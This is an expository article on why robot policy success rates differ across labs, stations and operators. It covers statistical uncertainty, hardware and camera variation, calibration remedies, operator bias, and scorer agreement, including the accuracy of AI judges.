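# Making robot policy evaluations comparable across labs and physical sites

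## What a robot success rate measures and why sites disagree

A robot policy is a learned program that turns camera images, readings of the robot's own state and a written instruction into robot actions. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, which are neural networks trained on images, text and recordings of people steering robots. Developers compare policies chiefly by success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot meets the criterion for its task. Each lab measures success rate with its own robots, room and staff, and the same policy can do well in one lab and badly in another. Comparing two published success rates therefore requires knowing how much each depends on the policy and how much on the lab.

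A rollout is one attempt at a task, such as putting a cup on a coaster, by a physical robot. A station is the robot arm together with its cameras, table, computer and calibration. An operator sets out the objects, starts the policy, stops the arm at the end and often decides whether the rollout succeeded. A site is the whole lab, including its room, equipment and staff, and it may have several stations. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a fleet of robots that outside researchers can use over the internet. Putting a cup on a coaster is one of its thirty tasks. In ten rollouts each, the policy π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence succeeded nine times, its predecessor π0 five times, and Microsoft's CogACT twice.

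To count successes, evaluators must first agree on what a success is. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto et al., 2024) describes a robot that poured ice from a cup into a sink, hesitated, then set the cup on the table and tipped it over. Of the three authors watching, two called this a failure and one called it a success. A lenient site will report a higher success rate than a strict one for identical robot behaviour.

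### How much of a score is luck

Suppose the criterion is clear and nobody touches the setup. The count will still change from one batch of rollouts to the next. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two policies on moving an energy bar to a wooden tray, and one succeeded in 14 of 20 rollouts, the other in 13. A Wilson interval expresses how little such a count pins down. It gives a range of underlying success rates that fit the count, built so that over many repetitions about 95% of such ranges contain the true rate. With p the observed share, n the number of rollouts and z = 1.96, its two ends are

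(p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval is about 48% to 85% for 14 successes in 20, and 43% to 82% for 13. The paper rightly draws no conclusion about which policy was better.

Ten rollouts leave even more uncertainty. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on automating the training of robot policies, lists the interval for every possible number of successes out of ten. Nine successes give an interval of 60% to 98%, five give 24% to 76%, and two give 6% to 51%. On the coaster task, the data therefore separate π0.5 from CogACT, but π0's true success rate could be close to either one's. In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that their policy nearly doubled the success rate of its closest competitor on an arm that was not used in training, but the counts were 13 of 20 and 7 of 20, and the two intervals overlap. The simulation benchmark *RoboLab*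 (2026) recommends at least 100 attempts per task to resolve differences smaller than ten percentage points.

All these intervals assume that every rollout draws on one fixed underlying rate, so they cover only luck at one station under one set of conditions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts of a shirt-folding task, and then in 0 of 8 from the same starting layouts after staff reorganised the lab. Something about the lab had changed, because eight straight failures would happen only about once in 4,400 tries if the true rate had stayed at 65%. Even at 43%, the bottom of the Wilson interval, the chance is only about 1%.

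### The parts of a score

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, a benchmark that spans 124 sites, put the difficulty plainly: outcomes depend jointly on the policy, the robot setup, the starting conditions and the surroundings. A simple measurement model writes this dependence as a sum, with each term in percentage points above or below an overall average:

observed success rate = overall average + policy + site + station + operator + scene + policy-by-site interaction + chance

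The policy term is the quantity a comparison is meant to estimate. The site term, or site effect, raises or lowers every policy's results alike at one lab, as harsh light or a slippery table might. The station term does the same for a single robot and its cameras, and it can be large even between two arms of the same model. In *SPACE*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) saw a policy's success rate fall from 98% to 18% when they moved it to a second unit. The operator term reflects operators' habits in placing objects and judging outcomes.

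The scene term covers the exact starting arrangement. In the shirt-folding test of Kress-Gazit and colleagues, before the reorganisation, two policies had overall success rates of 72% and 80%, but both succeeded every time from three of the five starting layouts and mostly failed from another. A lab that happened to test one policy on the easy layouts and the other on the hard ones would have wrongly found a large difference between them. Operators also cannot restore a physical scene perfectly. *CLIFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning policies for humanoid robots, states that small changes in object placement, lighting or hardware wear can make a task considerably easier or harder.

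The remaining sources of variation are the policy-by-site interaction, which is how much more a site helps or hurts one policy than another, and chance, which is the variation left when everything else is held fixed.

A single success rate reflects the combined effects of the robot, its software and the lab. In *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026) had two robots open the doors of randomly arranged shelf units. Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, had a 71% success rate in one lab, while the wheeled Stretch 3 had an 18% success rate in another. Chance does not explain a gap that size. But each robot ran its own software in only one lab, so we cannot tell from these results how much of the 53-point gap is due to the robot, the software or the lab.

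### Repeatability and reproducibility

Repeatability is the agreement of results when the same station and operator repeat a test within a short time. The policy, site, station and operator terms in the model stay fixed, so only chance and small differences in the scene change the score. Reproducibility is the agreement of results when different sites, stations and operators run the same test. The site, station, operator and interaction terms then vary too. If the sources of variation are independent, the variance of results across sites equals the repeatability variance plus the variance each of these terms adds. Estimating each term's contribution requires a ring trial.

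Robotics papers use these terms loosely. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2025) uses "repeatability" for getting the same outcome when different parties test a robot at different times or places, which is reproducibility in the terms above. Evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the other. *RoboDojo* (2026) ran three policies through its 18 physical tasks three times, and the standard deviation of each policy's overall success rate was at most 1.3 points, though single tasks varied more. This suggests that overall results repeat well at one host, but it doesn't show what a second host would find. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a benchmark on a bank of low-cost arms, reports that each task ran on only one station, so agreement between stations remains untested.

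Direct checks of reproducibility are rarer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-REPLICA*, built a second copy of their low-cost station at another location. Four policies averaged success rates of 22%, 28%, 32% and 54% on the copy, against 21%, 29%, 32% and 53% on the original. The match is remarkably close, perhaps partly by luck. Each figure from the copy rests on 50 rollouts, and the Wilson interval around 54% runs from about 40% to 67%, wide enough to hide a site effect of ten points. *VLA-REPLICA* calls for more labs and repeated rounds to quantify the variation between sites.

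### Site effects and interactions in a worked example

Suppose three sites test policies A and B with so many rollouts that chance plays no part.

| Site | Policy A | Policy B | Average of the two | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 72.5% | +15 |
| 2 | 55% | 40% | 47.5% | +15 |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 55% | −10 |

Without site 3, the four results from sites 1 and 2 average 60%. Site 1 adds 12.5 points and site 2 subtracts 12.5, while policy A adds 7.5 and policy B subtracts 7.5. These effects reproduce all four results exactly, so there is no interaction between site and policy. A is better at both sites, yet B's 65% at site 1 beats A's 55% at site 2 because the 25-point gap between the sites is larger than the 15-point gap between the policies. A reader who knew B only from site 1 and A only from site 2 would pick the worse policy. The remedy is fairly simple in principle. If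 both sites also run the same frozen policy, called a reference policy, anyone can use its scores to measure the difference between the sites and subtract it.

At site 3, B leads by 10 points. If the site had shifted both policies' success rates equally, A would still lead by 15. This reversal is an interaction between policy and site, and subtracting a site average does not remove it. Averaged over the three sites, A leads by 6.7 points, which does not match the gap at any of them.

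The sum is a simplification, since a success rate cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Statisticians often work instead with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, as in the mixed-effects models that clinical trials use. On that scale, A's lead is 0.77 at site 1 and 0.61 at site 2, a slight interaction that the percentages did not show. The reversal at site 3 remains under any such change of scale, but chance could produce it in a small sample. If A were truly 15 points ahead at site 3 and each policy got only 20 rollouts, B would score higher roughly one time in eight.

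Real interactions between policy and setup do occur, and very small changes can cause them. Huang and colleagues compared π0.5 with ACT, a simpler policy that learns only from demonstrations of the tasks at hand, on folding a towel. In the standard setup, π0.5 succeeded in 100% of rollouts and ACT in 60%. After they moved the wrist camera 2 cm to the left, both scored 40%. When they instead switched off the lights in the enclosure, π0.5 scored 73% and ACT 7%. Moving the camera eliminated π0.5's lead and switching off the lights widened it, although the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each figure comes from 15 rollouts.

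In *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, Hwang, Seo and Won (2026) halved the controller gain, which governs how strongly the arm responds to a command. π0.5 fell from 108 successes in 120 simulated attempts to 23, while the older OpenVLA fell only from 96 to 82. A lab that tested only at the lower gain would have correctly reported that OpenVLA was far better.

*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa et al., 2026) gives the arithmetic behind all these cases. If a change of conditions moves policy i's success rate by δᵢ points and policy j's by δⱼ points, the margin between them changes by δᵢ − δⱼ, so it stays the same when both rates move by the same amount, however large.

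### Same score or same order

Sites can aim to agree on each policy's score or on how policies rank. Yakefu and colleagues call the first aim stability and the second fairness. An evaluation is stable if a policy gets similar results each time someone tests it on the same task, and fair if the ranking of several policies stays the same. Perfect stability would guarantee fairness, but fairness doesn't guarantee stability, because all the policies may score higher or lower together without changing rank.

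Getting the same score at every site is very hard because every term in the model except the policy must be small. Yakefu and colleagues report that a measured success rate can vary from 0% to 100% even when the props, task and policy stay the same.

A stable order of policies requires much less. When one operator runs both policies at one station in one session, the site, station and operator terms are the same for both and cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Gläßer and colleagues work out the same effect for scenes. Let σ² be the variance in difficulty between scenes, B the variance from luck in a single attempt at each task, J the number of attempts per task and K the number of scenes. If two robots face separate sets of scenes, the variance of the difference between their scores is 2(σ² + B/J)/K. If they face the same scenes, it is 2(B/J)/K. Sharing scenes removes the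 σ² term provided that each scene is equally hard for both robots, meaning there is no interaction between robot and scene.

Some evidence suggests that policy rankings are more stable than scores. Ide and colleagues reduced the number of actions simulated robots execute before taking a new camera image from 50 to 10. Scores rose by as much as 24 points, but the ranking did not reverse in any of the 40 comparisons between policies that execute 50 by default. Rankings can still change, however. When they deleted irrelevant text from the instructions in another set of tests, π0 went from 36.5 points ahead of a version of the small policy SmolVLA to 12.4 points behind it.

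A dependable ranking of policies does not show how well any of them performs. Policy A beats policy B whether their success rates are 80% and 65% or 15% and 0%, and a factory manager would want to know which. On the Unitree G1 humanoid, Nguyen and colleagues could rank policies by partial progress, which ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%, although none of them completed a single task. A ranking of A and B at one site also does not show how either compares with a policy C tested only at another site, unless some policy has been tested at both.

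Other fields have dealt with disagreement between sites for much longer than robotics has. In ring trials, many laboratories test the same item to measure how much a method's results vary within and between laboratories. Proficiency tests regularly check whether each laboratory's result is close enough to an accepted value. Multi-site clinical trials compare treatments within each hospital and then combine the differences to estimate an average effect and examine whether it varies between hospitals.

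## Differences between robots, cameras and rooms

A policy's score depends on a chain of equipment. Cameras capture images of the table, and sensors in the arm's joints measure its posture. The policy uses this information to compute a command, such as a 1 cm movement forward, and a controller, the software that drives the motors, carries it out. The gripper then touches an object and the cameras record the result. Two stations built from the same parts list can differ at any point in this chain. Some differences affect the policy's inputs and others affect how the robot moves in response, so positioning a camera correctly does not fix an arm that moves less far than commanded.

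### Cameras, light and background

A policy trained with its camera in one place learns which arm movements go with which positions in the image. If the camera is moved, an object that has not moved appears elsewhere in the image, and the policy reaches for the wrong spot. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) reports that, for a π0-type policy trained from a single viewpoint, a 15° camera shift cut the success rate to 6.3%.

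Training on several viewpoints helps, but how much depends on the task. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports tests on real robots with cameras in positions absent from the training data. On a task with headphones and a stand, a policy trained on mixed views succeeded in 5 of 30 rollouts. Extra training to keep its actions consistent across views raised that to 14. On a task with a laptop lid, the policy with the extra training succeeded in all 30. The paper attributes the difference to the fine alignment the headphones need, since depth is hard to judge from a new angle, while the lid is larger and contact with it guides the motion. A displaced camera can therefore lower a lab's success rate by different amounts on different tasks.

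Lighting and camera exposure, which is how much light the camera collects for each frame, both change the brightness, colours and shadows in an image. A camera on automatic exposure brightens a dim scene, so two labs can get different images from identical cameras. Huang and colleagues, whose towel-folding results appeared above, tested three tasks with 15 rollouts each. Across the tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 26 of 45 rollouts in the standard enclosure, 14 with the enclosure's lights off, and 7 with the wrist camera 2 cm out of place. ACT, a simpler policy, went from 9 successes to 1 with the lights off and 6 with the camera displaced.

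A policy can fail because of a change that people don't notice. The standard example is a shirt-folding policy, described by Kress-Gazit and colleagues in 2024, that failed all eight rollouts after staff reorganised the lab. Those rollouts tested four original layouts twice each, including two of the easy ones, so hard layouts do not explain the failures. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suspected a shift in conditions but did not identify it, and they could detect it only because they had kept the layouts fixed. Their policies learned from demonstrations of one task, so the result doesn't settle how later, much larger models would perform.

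### Joint readings and the position of the arm

Each joint has an encoder, a sensor that measures the joint's angle, and someone has to set which reading counts as zero. If the zero at the shoulder is off by 2°, a gripper 60 cm from the shoulder will be about 2 cm from where it should be.

*Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) distinguishes two faults that send the arm to the wrong angle. With an actuation bias, the joint readings still give the arm's actual angle, so a policy that uses them may be able to detect the error. With an encoder offset, the readings give the intended angle instead. They look exactly as they did in training, so only the camera images can reveal the error.

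In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team ran a fine-tuned π0.5 on a robot with miscalibrated joint zeros, and all 30 rollouts failed. The team also trained policies on recordings from robots with a mix of calibrations. The success rate was 66.7% when some of the recordings matched the test robot's calibration and 26.7% when none did. Success therefore depends on whether the test robot's calibration matches that of the robots that supplied the training data, so a lab could calibrate its arm perfectly and still score badly with a policy trained on data from arms with different joint zeros.

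The position of the whole arm can also differ slightly between robots. In *ALOHA Unleashed*, Zhao, Tompson and colleagues (2024) measured three distances describing the base positions on each of 12 robots in Google DeepMind's fleet of two-armed ALOHA 2 machines. One distance ranged from 268 to 278.5 mm and another from 268.5 to 279.5 mm, so nominally identical machines in one organisation differed by up to about a centimetre. The third varied by only 4.5 mm among the 11 robots with a legible entry. The measurements date from some months after the paper's experiments, although Zhao and colleagues say that similar discrepancies existed at the time.

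A rotated base misdirects the many policies that issue relative commands, such as a movement 10 cm forward. If the base points 15° to one side, that movement ends about 2.6 cm off course. Hwang and colleagues applied this rotation in simulation, and π0.5 fell from 108 successes in 120 attempts to 25. X-VLA, which outputs absolute target positions for the gripper, fell only from 116 to 114. The rotation therefore widened X-VLA's lead from 8 successes to 89.

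### How an arm responds to a command

Even two arms of the same model can respond differently to identical commands. The clearest evidence is the SPACE experiment, which Lee and colleagues published in June 2026. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 demonstrations of moving a box from the floor to a desk, all recorded on one Franka Research 3 (FR3) arm. The policy learned to predict control commands, which specify the change in gripper position and orientation that the controller should try to produce. Lee and colleagues then ran 50 rollouts on that arm and 50 on a second FR3. As noted earlier, the success rate was 98% on the first arm and 18% on the second.

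One arm dates from 2022 and the other from 2024. Both used the same controller, with equal settings for inertia and gravity compensation. Chance is also an implausible explanation, since the Wilson interval for 9 successes in 50 trials is 10% to 31%.

To compare the arms without the policy, Lee and colleagues recorded a single movement of 180 time steps on the first arm, then sent the same commands to the second arm 50 times from the same starting pose. The second arm strayed from the recorded path by 32.6 mm on average, compared with 6.3 mm for the first arm. The replay used no camera or neural network, so the discrepancy must come from the arms and their setup.

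A robot arm often moves less than it is commanded to. Demonstrators compensate by commanding larger movements, and the policy learns these exaggerated commands. The amount of exaggeration needed varies from arm to arm. Lee and colleagues attribute this variation to wear, manufacturing differences and setup details such as cable tension, but they did not test these causes separately.

Their alternative is to train the policy on the movement that the gripper actually made, which they call a Cartesian state delta, written Δp. A small model then converts the desired movement into a command u for the particular arm:

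u = WΔp + b

Here W is a matrix and b a vector. To estimate them, the arm makes ten short random movements, which takes about a minute. During each rollout, the software compares the commands with the resulting movements and keeps adjusting W and b. With this method, the success rate on the second arm was 84%, with a Wilson interval of 71% to 92%. Both policies ran with the second arm's cameras, table and lighting, so those can hardly explain the 66-point gap between them. On the same box task, the method succeeded in only 3 of 20 rollouts without the adjustments during rollouts, and it never succeeded without the initial fit.

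This is strong evidence that two units of the same model can differ enough to ruin a score. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the experiment involved only two arms and one task.

Changing the controller settings on a single arm can lower success rates in a similar way. When Lee and colleagues raised the controller's gain by half, the command-predicting policy reached past the box every time, and its success rate fell from 98% to 0%. Doubling the control rate from 15 to 30 commands per second reduced its success rate by 48%, because each command had less time to take effect and the arm fell short. The policy with the adapter kept working in both cases. Two labs that run the same policy with different controller settings are in effect testing different systems.

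Delay also changes the effect of a command. Outside researchers who use Yakefu and colleagues' online robot fleet run the policy on their own computers. The robot executes incoming actions in order from a queue, and the researchers can't withdraw an action once they have sent it. Their software can work out how old each image is from exact timestamps, but a slow connection still forces the policy to act on older images or commit to actions further ahead. An arm moving at 10 cm per second travels 2 cm in 200 milliseconds. Delays of that size can arise even without a network. Maniformer found that when people steer robots by hand, smoothing filters that take less than a millisecond to compute can add over 200 milliseconds of lag to the motion.

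Earlier cross-robot tests found less severe problems. In work by Ahn, Zhu and colleagues (2019), two groups 60 miles apart built the same three-fingered robot hand from written instructions. *ROBEL* reports that policies still worked on a copy of the hand they had not been trained on. But the hardware soon changed. Over about a year, one site broke 19 of the 150 motors it had bought, and the other broke 10 of 40.

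*Integrated Benchmarking and Design for Reproducible and Accessible Evaluation of Robotic Agents* (Tani, Daniele and colleagues, 2020) tested small wheeled robots on following a lane in a model town. The standard deviation of a robot's sideways position was 1.3 cm over nine runs of one robot and 3.4 cm over nine runs spread across three robots. It was 2.5 cm when one robot in Zurich and another in Chicago did six runs each. The two-lab figure is lower than the three-robot figure probably because of which robots were used. Lane following tolerates more error than grasping, since a robot can drift a few centimetres and recover, whereas a gripper that is off by 3 cm usually misses the object.

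### Grippers, tables and objects

A different gripper changes the wrist camera's view and the physical contact with objects. Hwang and colleagues separated these effects in simulation, where they could combine one gripper's appearance with another's physics. They replaced the standard gripper of a Franka Panda arm with an industrial one whose fingers reach 42 mm further. The table gives successes in 100 attempts for the vision-language-action models π0.5, X-VLA, GR00T N1.7 and τ0-VLA.

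| Gripper in simulation | X-VLA | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | τ0-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original look and physics | 89 | 82 | 94 | 97 |
| New look, original physics | 0 | 2 | 72 | 49 |
| Original look, new physics | 43 | 35 | 29 | 9 |
| New look and physics | 0 | 1 | 16 | 13 |

X-VLA and π0.5 suffered most from the new appearance, while GR00T and τ0-VLA suffered most from the new physics. Repainting a gripper would therefore hurt different policies than fitting longer fingers would. Grip force is another setting that labs may not report. With the new physics and the original appearance, lowering the force from 140 to about 20 newtons cut GR00T's successes from 29 to 14 but barely affected X-VLA and π0.5.

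Table height matters for similar reasons. On a table 1 cm lower than the one used in training, objects appear slightly smaller in overhead camera images, and a gripper that descends to its usual height may close above a thin object.

Objects can also differ in ways that cameras don't show, such as weight. Lee and colleagues added metal pieces to their box, which raised its weight from 90 to 530 grams. The command-predicting policy still grasped the box but never lifted it. With the adapter, which detected the shortfall and commanded more upward movement, the success rate was 92%. Two labs could therefore report opposite results if they use the same box but fill it differently.

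### Remedies and what they leave uncorrected

The cheapest remedy for a misplaced camera is an overlay. Software superimposes a reference image on the live video, and a person moves the camera or the objects until the two match. Overlays also limit an operator's freedom in placing objects. But matching the images doesn't guarantee that objects are in the right place relative to the arm. If the camera has drifted by 1 cm since someone took the reference image, an operator who moves a cup until the images match will put it in the wrong place.

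An AprilTag, a printed square pattern from which software can calculate a camera's position and angle, helps match the camera's placement to a target. In Huang and colleagues' setup, the user fixes a 4 cm tag against the base of the arm and adjusts the overhead camera until its position is within 1 cm of the target on each axis and its angles are within 1°. The user then does a final overlay check, because the tag can still leave a slight misalignment.

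These tolerances are large enough to matter. At a distance of one metre, a tilt of 1° shifts the view by about 1.7 cm. *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites a policy whose success rate fell from 98% to 64% when the assumed camera position was off by 1 cm and the angle by 5°, although that policy worked from image masks and may be unusually sensitive. The tag also covers only the overhead camera, so users align the wrist camera by overlay alone. π0.5 lost most of its successes when the wrist camera was displaced by 2 cm.

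A light box reduces differences between rooms. Huang and colleagues put the workspace inside a white photographic enclosure about 80 cm wide, with three LED panels. The interior is so bright that anything outside the box appears black to the camera, so the lab's background and lighting don't affect the image. But the box doesn't address differences between robot arms, and it only suits small tabletop tasks. A score obtained inside it also only shows how the policy performs under that one kind of light.

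Calibrating each arm separately addresses joint offsets. The SO-101, the low-cost arm in Huang and colleagues' setup, consists of 3D-printed parts and hobby-grade motors, and each motor's encoder reports a number from 0 to 4,095. Because people assemble the arms by hand, the same number means a different angle on each one. Huang and colleagues define a shared action space, a common set of units for all SO-101 arms. The user first holds the arm in a standard L shape and records each encoder's value as its zero, then swings every joint to both ends of its range. For one joint, let a₀ be the zero value and r half the distance between the two end values. The software converts a policy's output u into a raw motor value a with

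a = a₀ + r × u/180

Suppose a joint on arm 1 has its zero at 2,050 and its ends at 1,000 and 3,000, so r is 1,000. An output of 36 becomes 2,050 + 200 = 2,250. On arm 2, the same joint has its zero at 1,930 and its ends at 880 and 2,880, so r is again 1,000 and the same output becomes 1,930 + 200 = 2,130. Both joints turn by the same amount from the L shape. If arm 2 had received arm 1's raw value of 2,250, the joint would have turned about 10.5° too far.

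The accuracy of the conversion depends on how carefully the user calibrates the robot. If the user holds a joint 3° away from the true L shape, that joint will be 3° off in every later movement. If the user stops short of the ends of the range and r comes out at 950, the joint makes each movement 5% too small. In an informal check, Huang and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 5° to the calibration, and π0.5 missed the objects and completed none of the three tasks. Even a perfect calibration corrects only geometry. It sends the right target to the motor, but a worn or sagging joint may still not reach it.

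Correcting how the arm responds to commands requires moving it and measuring what happens, as Lee and colleagues' adapter does. In Hwang and colleagues' simpler version, the arm makes six small test movements, and software calculates the correction that makes the arm respond like the training robot. With the base rotated by 15°, this raised π0.5's successes from 25 to 110 out of 120. The method works only for policies that issue relative commands. A correction applied to every policy at a station can be treated as part of the station's setup, but the comparison may be unfair if one team brings its own, because it then measures the policy and the correction together.

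Evaluators can cancel out any remaining differences between stations by rotating the policies so that each runs equally often on every robot. Tani and colleagues argue for testing on a sample of robots, because no single robot stays the same forever and policies that tolerate variation will score better across a sample.

The gap between two policies can still depend on the robot. On Lee and colleagues' first arm, the policy with the adapter scored 96%, about level with the command-predicting policy, and on the second it led by 66 points. Rotating both policies over both arms would give it an average lead of 32 points. With only two stations, that average depends heavily on which two the lab owns.

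### Whether large models make this control unnecessary

Yakefu and colleagues use overlays to place objects but deliberately do not control some other conditions, including day-to-day changes in light and slow camera drift. They argue that a good policy should cope with such variation, and that models with billions of parameters largely do. To support this, they took one input from a typical run, edited the images by hand, for example by changing the background or covering areas, and found that the models' predicted actions stayed largely the same.

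The test is too small to be strong evidence. It used a single moment from one run, with no rollouts, so it produced no success rates. During a rollout, each action affects the next image, and small errors can accumulate or cancel out. Editing an image also leaves the geometry intact, so a new background doesn't change where the cup appears relative to the gripper, whereas moving the camera does.

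The physical tests by Huang and colleagues partly support the argument. In the dark, π0.5 lost 12 of its 26 successes, while the much smaller ACT lost nearly all of its successes. But π0.5 lost 19 of the 26 when the camera moved 2 cm, and in Lee and colleagues' experiment it lost 80 points on a second arm. Greater model size seems to help a policy tolerate changes in the room's appearance, but it seems to help much less with changes in camera position or in how the arm moves.

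Varied training data may matter as much as model size. The policies of Zhao and colleagues have about 217 million parameters, far fewer than the models Yakefu and colleagues refer to. They were trained on about 26,000 demonstrations from ten uncalibrated robots in two buildings. The shirt-hanging policy sometimes succeeded on a robot that was not in its training data, in a home with white walls, although the paper gives no success rate for that setting. Zhao and colleagues speculate that their policies learn to steer the gripper relative to what the cameras show, which would make a one-centimetre difference in base position matter less.

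A benchmark meant to reward robust policies can reasonably leave lighting uncontrolled, but the comparison is then fair only if every policy is tested under the same mix of conditions.

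## Differences between operators

Most robot tests are run by people, whose decisions affect the scores. Operators arrange the objects, stop the robot and judge the outcome, and at some benchmarks they also choose the task. If an operator's habit raises or lowers every policy's results equally, its effect is part of the operator term in the measurement model. A habit that favours one policy is a bigger problem because it changes the gap between policies and looks like a real difference.

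### Preparing the scene

Yakefu and colleagues compared three kinds of operator, whom they call testers, on two tasks. The experienced testers had collected the demonstrations used to train the policies, and they tried to place objects as they had during collection. The ignorant testers had never seen the task and began right after reading the instructions. The adaptive testers were the policies' developers, who wanted a high score.

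The measured success rate depended considerably on who ran the test. Adaptive testers got better results than the others, and ignorant testers got less stable results. Yakefu and colleagues attribute the adaptive testers' advantage to a "sweet-spot effect". On a task with a box, the policy was more likely to succeed when the box was at certain positions and angles. Adaptive testers found these by watching earlier rollouts and kept using them, while moving the box seemingly at random. Ignorant testers could accidentally choose a sweet spot or a spot where the policy tended to fail, and they didn't know how widely to vary the positions.

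Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time when the box starts in one third of the table and 30% of the time when it starts elsewhere. An operator who spreads the starting positions evenly across the table will measure a success rate of about 50%. One who puts the box in the easier third two times out of three will measure about 70%.

Two tasks are too few to establish how large the effect usually is. But the effect is consistent with the shirt-folding results described earlier, in which success depended heavily on the starting layout.

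Yakefu and colleagues fix the starting scenes in advance so that the tester doesn't choose them. The tester places the objects using the kind of image overlay described earlier, with reference images taken from the opening frames of demonstrations that no policy trains on. Yakefu and colleagues report that results were even more stable this way than with experienced testers, and the tester no longer needs to know the training data. Developers could in theory tune their policies to the fixed set of scenes, though Yakefu and colleagues had not seen this happen.

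Software can also choose the starting scenes. In *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on collecting robot training data, a program picks positions that cover the workspace evenly and the operator follows a diagram for each rollout, which leaves a record of every scene. The operators in *ArmnetBench v0.1* varied object positions by hand within set ranges and did not record them, so nobody can check afterwards whether one policy got easier scenes.

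### Choosing the task and stopping the robot

Operators influence results even more when they choose the task. In the Open Track of their benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues let operators make up tasks from whatever objects are at hand and rate the difficulty from 1 to 10. Policies succeeded in 30.7% of rollouts on tasks rated 1 to 4, and in 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10. A site whose operators choose hard tasks would therefore report far lower success rates than one whose operators choose easy tasks, even with identical robots.

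Nguyen and colleagues, like the earlier benchmark *RoboArena* (2025), deal with this by comparing two policies with each other on each task. The comparison is fair but not always informative, since two complete failures on a very hard task don't help to rank the policies. The difficulty ratings may also be biased, because operators record them along with the outcomes, and a task may seem harder after two robots have failed at it.

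An operator who stops the robot early can record a failure where a slow policy would have succeeded. *ArmnetBench v0.1* set no fixed time limits, so one operator could give up on a robot that paused while another kept waiting. Impatient operators lower the scores of slow policies most. Nguyen and colleagues do set limits for their predefined tasks, such as 20 seconds for closing a laptop.

Their operators may also stop a robot that risks damaging something, and the rollout then counts as a failure. On two tasks for a two-armed robot, operators ended the test early for safety, after one rollout of the policy LingBot-VLA v2 and after nine of GR00T N1.7. The benchmark scored the rest of the 25 rollouts planned for each as failures, so a single decision to stop determined 24 of LingBot's 25 results on that task. The rule is reasonable because a policy that endangers the equipment isn't usable,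 but a more tolerant operator might have let the test continue.

Yakefu and colleagues limit the operator's discretion with a rule about retries, although the operator still has to decide what counts as a retry. They subtract half a point for each retry and end the rollout if the points for a stage of the task fall below zero or the robot fails more than four retries in a row.

### Scoring the outcome

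Operators also disagree about how to judge the same rollout. Kress-Gazit and colleagues argue for detailed criteria, using the example of an ice-pouring robot whose rollout three of them disagreed about. Under their suggested wording, the robot must pour all the ice into the sink and put the cup back without tipping it over, so that rollout would count as a failure. They also recommend that the task's designer write the criterion and someone else apply it, because this exposes gaps in the wording.

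A small difference in how strictly operators score rollouts can change a comparison between policies. When Nguyen and colleagues tested policies on closing a laptop, they counted a rollout as a success only if the lid was completely closed. π0.5 succeeded in 17 of 25 rollouts, and MolmoAct2, another vision-language-action model, succeeded in 7. But π0.5 got the lid at least nearly closed in all 25 rollouts, and MolmoAct2 did so in 24. A scorer who overlooked narrow gaps would have cut π0.5's lead from ten rollouts to one.

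The share of rollouts on which two scorers agree overstates their consistency, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the share of labels that would match if each scorer assigned as many successes and failures as they actually did, but at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

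*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating AI coding systems, gives an example that also applies to robot evaluation. Two scorers judge 100 rollouts. Each calls 90 a success and 10 a failure, and they disagree on 10, so observed agreement is 0.90. By chance, both would say success with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would say failure with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Expected agreement is therefore 0.82, and κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each scorer had called half the rollouts successes, the same 90% agreement would give a κ of 0.80.

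Kappa can differ between two labs simply because one tests better policies. It is undefined when all the labels are the same, as they would be for the Unitree G1 humanoid, on which no policy completed a task. Kappa also doesn't show which scorer is more lenient, so labs should compare the scorers' success rates as well.

### Agreement between people and with AI judges

People agree fairly well on whether a robot video contains an error, though less so for long videos. In *RoboGaze* (2026), two people independently marked errors in each of 914 clips. Their agreement on whether a clip contained any error was κ = 0.74 overall, 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds, and 0.63 for clips longer than 80 seconds. The clips are used to evaluate world models, which are programs that predict how a scene will change, and the errors include implausible physics as well as problems with the task.

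In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers graded 908 successful attempts as high, medium or low quality, with an agreement of κ = 0.85. Comparisons between labs most need a measure of agreement on whether physical rollouts succeeded, which this figure does not provide.

Many labs now use vision-language models, AI systems that process images and text, to judge recordings of robot attempts. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) compared 13 such judges with the original labels of 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, for which guessing scores 0.5. The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. It reached 0.90 on one source but only 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depends on contact that is hard to see.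 The one model whose reasoning the study examined closely tended to assume success when the evidence was ambiguous.

*OSCAR* (2026) found the opposite bias in OpenAI's GPT-5. On 100 RoboArena videos, half of them successes, GPT-5's label matched the human label 78 times (κ = 0.56). It labelled 90% of the failures correctly but only 66% of the successes.

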